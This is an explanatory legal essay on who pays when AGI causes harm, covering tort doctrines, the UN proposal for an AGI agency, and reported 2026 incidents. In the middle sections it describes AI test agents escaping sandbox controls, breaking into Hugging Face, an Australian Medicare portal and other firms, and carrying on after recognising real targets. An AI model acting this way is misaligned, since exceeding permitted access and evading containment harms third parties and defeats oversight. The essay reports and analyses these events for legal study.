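# Liability for harm caused by AGI: national law and the role of an international AGI agency

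## Liability law and the proposal for an international AGI agency

Under liability law, a court can order one party to pay for harm that another has suffered. The oldest cases concern careless people and dangerous animals, and later ones concern faulty goods and heavy industry. Artificial intelligence fits none of these categories well, because an AI system can do damage that nobody ordered, and the company that trained it, the business that ran it and the person who gave it a task can each blame someone else. Deciding who is liable is harder still with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks and can act on its own. In May 2025 a panel of experts urged the United Nations to study whether it should have an agency for AGI. No such agency exists, and for now national courts decide who pays, mostly under rules older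 than the technology.

### What liability law is for

Liability can compensate victims, deter harm and spread losses. If a factory fire reaches the house next door, the neighbour bears the loss unless a court orders the factory's owner to pay. Victims care most about this compensation, while economists tend to stress deterrence. Suppose a machine has a one in a hundred chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, an expected harm of $100,000 a year. If the owner will have to pay for the damage, they have a reason to spend up to $100,000 a year on a precaution that removes the risk. Without liability, their only reasons to do so are conscience and reputation. Liability also spreads losses across many people. A bill of $10 million would ruin almost any household, but a manufacturer with a million customers can recover it by adding $10 to each price, and insurers do much the same through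 premiums.

Compensation and deterrence can conflict. A taxpayer-funded scheme could compensate every victim without deterring anyone. If a court awards more than a company can pay, the victims are not fully compensated, and the award deters the company only up to the value of its assets.

A regulator can require tests or licences and fine a company that ignores the rules before anyone is harmed. Criminal law punishes wrongdoing. A prosecutor acts for the state and usually has to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and any fine goes to the treasury. In a civil claim, the victim sues and keeps the money, and in English and American courts has to show only that the facts are more likely true than not. One accident can lead to all of these proceedings at once. Civil liability is particularly attractive for a fast-moving technology because lawmakers do not need to know in advance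 which precautions work. The company that will pay for an accident has a reason to find out. But the payment comes after the harm, so it is of little help if the harm is very large.

### The elements of a claim and the kinds of liability

A plumbing accident illustrates what a victim normally has to prove. A plumber fits a pipe joint in an upstairs flat but forgets to tighten it. Overnight, water leaks through the ceiling of the flat below and ruins a piano.

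The neighbour must first show that the plumber owed them a duty of care. The plumber had to protect people whom bad plumbing could foreseeably hurt, including someone living directly underneath, even without a contract. The neighbour must then show that the plumber breached that duty. A reasonably careful plumber would have tightened the joint and run the tap to test it, and this one did not. The breach must also have caused the harm. The water came from that joint and not from the neighbour's own radiator, and the piano would have survived if the plumber had done the job properly. Courts also exclude consequences that are too remote, so the plumber probably does not pay for a recording contract that the pianist loses the following year. Finally, the neighbour must have suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, here to the ceiling and the piano. A claim that lacks any of these elements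 fails. Courts in continental Europe arrange the elements differently but look for much the same things.

The plumber's case is one of fault liability, a duty to pay that arises only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care or meant the harm. If the plumber had done everything right and the joint had split because of a flaw in the metal, the neighbour would rely on product liability, a producer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. If a demolition firm next door had brought the ceiling down with explosives, many courts would apply strict liability, a duty to pay that does not depend on carelessness. Vicarious liability, a duty to pay for a wrong by someone acting on one's behalf, lets the neighbour sue the company that employs the plumber.

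Sometimes a loose joint and flawed metal together cause a flood. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole sum from either the plumber or the manufacturer, and whoever pays must recover the other's share. If one of them is bankrupt, the other bears the loss instead of the victim. This matters a good deal for AI because several companies often contribute to a single system, and some of them are small.

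### Why a general system that acts by itself is harder

Experts have not agreed on one definition of AGI. *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), an announcement from the Millennium Project think tank, describes systems that match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The panel's own terms of reference defined AGI more strictly, as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems. Estimates of when AGI will arrive depend on the definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly, Jerome Glenn, the panel's chair and the Millennium Project's chief executive, noted that some people think AGI has already arrived by the looser definition. He said systems that rewrite their own code and improve themselves could be two to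 five years away.

Liability depends less on whether a system is called AGI than on how general it is and whether it can act without supervision. An ordinary machine does a few things in a place its owner has chosen. The maker of a lathe can list the ways it might injure someone, fit a guard and print a warning, and after an accident an engineer can usually find the part that broke. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, without approval of each step. No such list exists for an agent, because the ways it might cause harm change with the task it is given.

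This makes most of what a victim has to prove harder to establish. A developer can hardly foresee every person whom a general system might affect, so the limits of its duty are unclear. To show breach, the victim must identify a precaution that somebody should have taken, and experts may disagree about whether one existed for a new kind of failure. The chain of causation may run through thousands of steps on other people's computers, and the system may behave differently when investigators run it again. An autonomous action, one that no person ordered or approved, also lacks the careless human being that a fault claim needs. According to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, companies' systems will become more able to cause catastrophes without a human intermediary as the companies approach AGI.

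Courts have long made employers and dog owners pay for some of the harm that their employees and dogs cause without being ordered to, so the problem is less new than it may seem. An AGI differs in the range of things it can do, its speed, and the number of parties that could plausibly be held liable as an employer would be.

Four parties could pay instead of the victim:

- The developer is the company that trains the model.
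- The operator is the business or public body that runs the AI system for its own purposes; many statutes say "deployer".
- The user is the person who gives the system its task.
- A state could pay because it ran the system itself, or because it failed in a duty under international law to keep activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries.

One company can fill several of these roles. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into the online platform Hugging Face between May and July 2026 during a test that OpenAI had started, so the developer was also running the system.

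In a hypothetical case, a company in country A trains a model that a firm in country B uses to trade electricity. An employee of the firm tells the model to cut costs, and it takes a step that nobody approved, causing a deadly blackout in country C. The developer can argue that the firm chose a risky use, and the firm can reply that it had no means of inspecting the model. The employee's instruction was lawful. Country A may never have inspected the model. The victims' families, who had no dealings with any of these parties, face courts and laws in three countries.

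### The expert panel's proposal of May 2025

Harm that crosses borders in this way is the obvious argument for an international body. The most direct proposal for one came from the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA), whose members are former presidents of the Assembly. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the council called for a panel of experts on AGI. Glenn chaired the panel, whose nine members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its report is available in several languages, including Spanish, as UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025).

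The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session devoted to AGI and consider four measures. A global observatory would track research and give member states early warning. An international certification system would identify best practices and verify that an AGI is secure, stays under control and does not deceive. A framework convention, a treaty that sets out aims and leaves the detail to later protocols, would sort AGI into tiers of risk. Depending on the tier, states would respond with anything from common standards and licences to joint research facilities. The convention would also set red lines for development. For the fourth measure, the panel asked only for a study, preferably a fast one, of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. It mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a suggested model, but added that AGI is far more complex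 to govern than nuclear energy.

Liability appears once in the body of the report. In a passage on concentrated power and global instability, which the blog dw2 reproduced in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), the panel listed liability with intellectual property, human rights and sovereignty among the issues that "could overwhelm domestic and international legal systems". None of its four recommendations addresses liability, and it did not propose a rule on who pays, a duty to insure or a fund for victims. Some of its measures could still affect liability indirectly. A certificate might help a court decide what a careful developer would have done, and states could add a protocol on compensation to a framework convention, as they could on any other subject. These possibilities are inferred from the design, and the panel asked for neither. A separate survey by the Millennium Project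 did propose tying national liability laws to an agency.

The proposal also has little institutional weight behind it, because former presidents of the Assembly cannot bind anyone. *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (Galbavy, 2025), sent to the Secretary-General on behalf of Slovakia, conveyed a declaration in which the Council welcomed the panel's interim report and asked for the final version to go to the Assembly's President. The declaration also shows that the Council was still hoping for permanent observer status at the Assembly. The final report did reach the President. A year later, in May 2026, the agency and even its feasibility study were still only ideas, and Glenn was putting forward for discussion a draft resolution under which willing countries would set up a committee to produce the study.

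### What the United Nations has instead

Governments had meanwhile chosen lighter institutions than an international AGI agency. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, had recommended "light institutional mechanisms", and in August 2025 the General Assembly created two of them by consensus. The Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers only civilian AI.

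One body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They synthesise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The Assembly gave neither body the power to make binding rules, inspect a company, demand its records, hear a claim or pay a victim. It also told the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources.

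The Scientific Panel has not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. When a journalist asked why at the launch of the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Bengio, who by then also co-chaired this panel, answered that its role is not to make recommendations. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to supply evidence. That is a sensible limit for a scientific body, but it leaves the question of an agency to governments.

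Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Liability came up in general terms. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to align on how to test systems, measure risk and "assign responsibility", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The next day, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* that AI supply chains are spread over many countries, so fragmented rules make it hard to determine which law applies or who is responsible when harm occurs. Gill argued for practical bridges between national approaches rather than a single global model. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants at a related meeting in Geneva pressed for workable liability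 and remedy mechanisms, and for training judges to use them. Liability is not among the co-chairs' areas of convergence listed in the abstract of UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The four listed are the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights including the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

Pressure for a stronger body rose in the autumn. On 21 September the Scientific Panel issued its first thematic brief, on AI agents, in response to the Hugging Face breach. The brief traced the breach to a combination of several risk factors. Global Issues reported that Bengio named three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. A court would want such an analysis, but the Panel has no authority to compel companies to hand over the evidence for it. The same day, Guterres welcomed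 a call launched by Finland and Norway for UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists endorsers from 18 other countries and the President of the European Commission, but not the United States or China. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in Barbados on 23 November Guterres asked member states to agree by 2027 on a framework with independent oversight.

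Standards, verification and oversight are meant to prevent harm. If they fail and an AGI causes a blackout in country C, the families there still need someone to sue, a court that will hear their case and someone with the money to pay compensation. This section covers who should be liable, who should pay, and what an international agency could add that national courts cannot provide.

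## When an AI system acts on its own

### What counts as an autonomous action

Nobody orders or approves an autonomous action, but somebody usually gave the system a goal, and the system pursued it in a way that nobody had in mind.

Suppose the owner of a stationery shop asks an AI agent to find out what a rival charges for printer paper. If the agent breaks through the rival's login page and copies its trade prices without being told to, that is an autonomous action. If the owner tells the agent to break in, that is misuse, and the owner is as much a wrongdoer as someone who hires a burglar. If a programming error makes the agent load the rival's website so many times that the site goes down, the agent has malfunctioned, and an engineer can probably find the faulty code. If the agent mistakes the price of a single pack for the price of a box, so that the shop sells its paper at a loss, it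 has carried out a lawful instruction badly.

The autonomous break-in is a difficult case for the law because nothing malfunctioned, nobody gave a wrongful order, and the agent did its job well.

These categories overlap. For example, a tester may order an AI system to attack a practice target, and the system may mistakenly attack a real company, which nobody ordered it to do. The intrusions that AI companies disclosed in 2026 include cases like this and clearer cases of autonomous action.

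### The intrusions of 2026

The best documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They obtained Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and ran code on dozens of its servers over the following days. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company described the episode as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

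The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, but it found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI adds that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also lists as victims a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service.

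The order of events would matter to anyone trying to prove carelessness. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and, Axios reports, the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, closed some of the gaps and resumed testing. It says the managers who handled that incident did not know how far the agents had got. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring picked up the activity three days later, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

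The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal happened earlier but came to light later. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the portal, retrieved both public and non-public data, read parts of the program files and created a small test file on the server.

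OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government agreed that no personal information was involved. Australia's losses were therefore mostly the cost of investigating, closing the portal and moving its data to a safer system. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence. "It wasn't asked to," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

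Ministers were angrier about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach than about the damage. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email the following afternoon. OpenAI attributed the time between discovering the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

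Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Victims could not have done that search themselves because only OpenAI had the records, and people cannot sue over a breach they do not know about.

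After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional company, and the instructions said it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environment.

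One model took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security firm's infrastructure. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the other.

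Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends). This view has some merit, because the company had ordered a break-in, though not into these businesses. It fits less well with the four runs in which a model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but a court would be unlikely to read this statement about engineering as an admission of liability.

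Meta's case looks similar, with a testing contractor as another party for the developer to blame. The company said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and that a misconfiguration by the contractor, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access. The Indian Express, which reported this, got no immediate response from Irregular.

None of the breached organisations appears to have sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to, and according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, he strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent". But he also told the broadcaster CBS that he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable. The small losses probably explain much of this restraint, since staff time and replacement credentials are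 hardly worth years of litigation on an untested point of law.

### What Australia has done since

Computer-misuse offences often require intent, which is hard to find when no person chose to break in. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether to refer the breach to the police. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. When a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

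On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by several agencies, but it did not publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government intends to legislate in 2027.

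The agencies also suggested a new criminal offence of failure to prevent. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that conduct. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm or knew it was coming. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

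These regulatory and criminal measures would help victims find out what happened to them and might make developers more careful, but someone who lost money would still need a civil claim.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Burke was objecting to the idea of a "responsibility gap". The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article that machines which learn create such a gap, because their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a legal version. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, which is lawful. The system creates several other agents to collect material, and they copy a vast amount of copyrighted work. The user gave only a general instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons.

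The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No person intended the harmful act, foresaw it or controlled it.
2. A person is liable for harm only if they intended, foresaw or controlled the act that caused it.
3. The AI system itself cannot be liable, because the law treats it as property.
4. So nobody is liable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that somebody should pay has to reject at least one of them. Each kind of liability is a different way of doing that.

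Under fault liability, the second premise is false as it stands. The plumber who left the joint loose did not foresee the flood, but is liable because a careful plumber would have. Changing "foresaw" to "could reasonably have foreseen" fixes the premise, but the first premise then needs the same change, which makes it much harder to believe. Courts do not generally require a defendant to have predicted exactly how an accident would happen, as long as that general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could not have known that its models would pick Hugging Face, but it had warnings weeks beforehand that agents were getting round their restrictions.

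No one at OpenAI controlled the individual steps of the intrusion, but people there chose the test and the safeguards and could have ended the run.

The second premise does not apply in product liability, where in principle it makes no difference what anyone at the company intended or knew. Nor does it apply in strict liability, which rests on the view that a person who chooses to carry on a dangerous activity should be liable for the accidents it causes. Vicarious liability also avoids this premise, but it fits AI less well because it normally requires a wrong by the employee, and a system that is not a legal person cannot commit one. Some writers would instead reject the third premise and give AI systems a legal status of their own.

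A state's duty of due diligence also conflicts with the second premise, if "person" includes states, because a state is responsible for its own failure to take reasonable steps even if it knew nothing of the particular act. Supporters of a compensation fund, however, can accept the entire argument, because even if nobody is liable, it does not follow that the victims must bear the loss.

So the gap is much narrower than claimed. It exists if the law relies on fault alone and harm of that general kind was unforeseeable, or if everyone took reasonable care and the accident happened anyway. Victims of ordinary accidents sometimes go without compensation for the same reasons. Developers should also find it harder to plead unforeseeability as incidents accumulate, as legal experts told The Indian Express. For example, a developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers in 2027 can hardly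 claim that such break-ins were unknown.

Mukherjee and Chang are more worried, because they think that when many agents work together it may become impossible to trace the harm back to any particular person's decision. This is a serious problem of proof because a fault claim can fail for lack of evidence even if somebody was careless. They propose treating the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of a goal would be evidence of intent, its predictions evidence of foresight, and its safety features evidence of the care its makers took.

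The Hugging Face records suggest that this approach is useful but limited. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and the agents went ahead. A claimant would certainly want a judge to see that, but it is evidence of what the model generated and only weak evidence of what any employee knew at the time.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has banned the crudest version of the argument. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". A legal commentary on Mondaq connects the law to companies' attempts to present their AI tools as separate actors. In the best-known attempt, Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot,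 which had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else, perhaps the victim, was partly to blame and should bear part of the loss (comparative fault).

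If Services Australia had sued OpenAI in California, under Californian law, over the Medicare portal, OpenAI could not have defended itself by blaming the agent. It could have argued that nobody would expect a research task to end in a break-in, or that Services Australia was partly at fault for running an old and poorly protected system. It could also have argued that there was little damage to pay for.

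On the responsibility gap, California has stopped defendants from using the argument that an AI system acted by itself as a complete defence. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, for example by arguing that no reasonable developer could have predicted how the system acted. The two arguments are close, and good lawyers will no doubt recast the first as the second. The effect of the change may be modest, since the Mondaq commentary considers that the autonomy defence was already doubtful. The change probably matters most to businesses that use another company's model, because these businesses cannot plead autonomy either, even if they have no way of seeing how the model works.

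### The blackout case

The 2026 intrusions are a poor guide to who should pay for a disaster, because the losses were small and the developer was running its own model, so it was also the operator and set the task. In the electricity trader case, which is invented along with its figures, different parties fill these roles and the losses are larger.

As before, an employee of the trading firm tells the model to cut costs, and the model takes a step that nobody approved, which brings down the grid in country C. The model has no bug. The blackout kills 120 people and causes $30 billion of damage, including what courts would award for the deaths. The developer, in country A, has $10 billion in assets and insurance, and the operator, a small firm in country B, has $200 million. Nobody yet knows whether more careful testing or supervision would have prevented the accident.

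The operator is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court would award. If it alone is liable, the victims would share $200 million, less than one cent for every dollar they lost. If the developer alone is liable, they could recover at most a third of their losses. Even if a court holds both companies liable for the whole amount and takes everything they have, the victims would receive $10.2 billion, leaving $19.8 billion of their losses uncompensated.

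## Liability for carelessness and intent

The companies in the blackout case could not pay for all the harm, and under fault liability they would owe nothing unless the victims could show that one of them had been careless. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, and negligence is the part that covers carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, so a victim who sues a developer there will almost certainly claim negligence, perhaps alongside other claims.

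### Duty and breach

Like the plumber, a company owes a duty of care to strangers whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, as the legal publication Lawfare notes. The families in country C therefore need no contract with the developer. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a study for the research institute RAND, concludes that this duty applies to AI developers by default, even without legislation on AI liability. The duty covers storing and testing a model as well as releasing it, so it still applies when an accident happens during an internal test.

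When deciding whether a developer was careless, courts give a lot of weight to what other companies do. If most developers take a certain precaution, skipping it is strong evidence of carelessness. The RAND study mentions precautions such as testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how people use a model, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Because courts look at industry practice, developers help set their own legal standard. If one company publishes a better safety procedure, victims can more easily show that competitors who did not adopt it were careless. If the whole industry is lax, its practices give victims little evidence to use. Industry practice is only evidence, though, and a court can still find that a whole industry has been careless.

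### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, expressed reasonable care as a piece of algebra. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the right-hand side is the reduction in expected loss.

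Suppose a developer wants to test how well its model can hack. A stronger test enclosure, with no internet connection and staff watching around the clock, would cost $2 million. If the model's agents got out, they would do $100 million of damage on average. The developer has good reason to think the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $100,000. The developer need not build the enclosure under Hand's formula, and it is not liable even if the agents get out.

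Now suppose that agents escape from several companies' tests, and a careful developer would then put the chance at 1 in 20. The expected loss rises to $5 million, so the developer has to buy the enclosure. This is true even if the enclosure would stop only half of all escapes, since it would still reduce the expected loss by $2.5 million. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 raised the standard of care for its competitors as well as for itself, because it raised the probability that a careful developer would estimate before an accident. A developer's unpublished near misses also count against it if the victim can find out about them.

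Ramakrishnan gives a higher-stakes example, in which a developer with $5 billion of assets might cause $200 billion of harm. The last column follows from the others.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million |

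Moving from advanced to comprehensive measures costs another $150 million and cuts the expected harm by $800 million, so the Hand formula requires comprehensive measures. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives a company a reason to be careful even if the harm would bankrupt it, because a careful company pays no damages. The figures only partly support this. The company cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so with basic measures it faces $50 million of expected liability and a total cost of $60 million. If a court would accept advanced measures as careful enough, they are the better choice, at a total cost of $50 million. If the court would insist on comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million, a purely self-interested company does best to buy the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

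Juries seldom do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a new kind of AI accident either, so the formula is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for calculating an answer.

There may also be no precaution that the developer could have taken. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for frontier AI, argues that negligence law does not reach dangerous behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release such a model at all, just as courts have held that a drug company should not sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.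 The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan seems right about the doctrine, but in practice a court will probably be less willing to find a developer careless for releasing a model that millions of people find useful than for leaving out a safeguard.

### Foreseeability and causation

Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and whether the harm is too remote. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) points out that the two sides will describe the same accident differently. The blackout victims would say that an AI agent with access to an electricity market might foreseeably disrupt the supply. The developer would describe the exact sequence of trades and say that nobody could have foreseen it. A judge who accepts the developer's description will probably dismiss the claim.

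Abungu wants courts to settle foreseeability early and in general terms, by accepting that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Victims would still have to prove a breach and a close enough link to their injury. Abungu argues that developers who put performance first choose to make their systems opaque and hard to predict, so they should not benefit from the unpredictability. This is convincing if a more predictable design was available. But if nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that people can fully understand, the developer's only real choice was whether to release it. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it leaves out every intrusion of 2026.

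The RAND study calls foreseeability a "pliable" concept and predicts that courts in different states will disagree about it, especially when someone deliberately misuses a model. A risk looks more foreseeable if it has been publicly debated and less foreseeable if the harm has never happened.

A developer may also deny that any reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. In the Hugging Face case, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI had sealed its test environment off from the internet except for a utility that installs software packages, and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that utility. A developer in this position would argue that it could not have repaired a flaw nobody knew about. The victim would do better to argue that the developer should have blocked the utility's connection too, or stopped the test at the first warning. In one respect, causation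 is easier to prove when an AI acts autonomously than when someone misuses it, because the developer cannot blame an intervening criminal.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

A victim can examine its own computers, but the evidence of carelessness is mostly in the developer's test plans, monitoring alerts and staff messages. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. An American claimant can demand such documents before trial, and EU law has its own disclosure rules for product claims. An expert then has to explain the documents to a judge or jury. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models independently, and that these organisations rely on the companies for access. Some experts may therefore be reluctant to testify against the companies.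 The expense and uncertainty of proving carelessness reduce the settlement a victim can expect, even if the claim is good.

Claimants sometimes find specific evidence. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide have alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. In one of these cases, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The claimant could then put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already draw a similar inference from some accidents under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Either version would help a business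 whose computers an agent had broken into, since the business could probably prove the break-in and little else.

Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for risks. A test report that identifies a risk is evidence that the developer knew about it, and a developer that knew and did nothing may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. OpenAI's search of its own records, for instance, may have given more than 100 organisations evidence to use against it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but concludes that no liability rule can fully solve this problem and that regulators must make sure developers investigate.

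### Purely financial loss

If the blackout kills a patient or burns out the motors in a factory, the family and the factory's owner can claim for negligence, but a shop that only loses a day's sales usually cannot. American and English courts generally recognise no duty to protect others from purely financial loss without a special relationship, such as a contract or advice the victim was invited to rely on. Without this limit, a small mistake could make a company liable to millions of people who had each lost a little money.

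Negligence law's limit on claims for purely financial loss can leave a victim without a remedy when an AI agent does something that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that defrauds a stranger after a user tells it to keep an online business profitable. A human fraudster would be liable for deceit, but the model cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, and the developer deceived nobody. Even if the developer was careless, the stranger cannot recover in negligence because they lost only money.

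Ramakrishnan proposes a narrow new duty to take care not to release agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did the same. He cites as precedent a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who committed fraud, even though the victim's loss was purely financial. The comparison is helpful, but that claim relied on what the bank knew or should have known about the employee's past behaviour, and the developer of a new model may have had no such warning.

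### Claims and offences that require intent

Hacking laws protect people whose only loss is the cost of dealing with an intruder. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows prosecutors to bring charges and victims to sue. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, a person breaks this law by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond their authorisation, and obtaining information. A human who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would be an obvious defendant, but it is much harder to find a person at OpenAI who intended the access.

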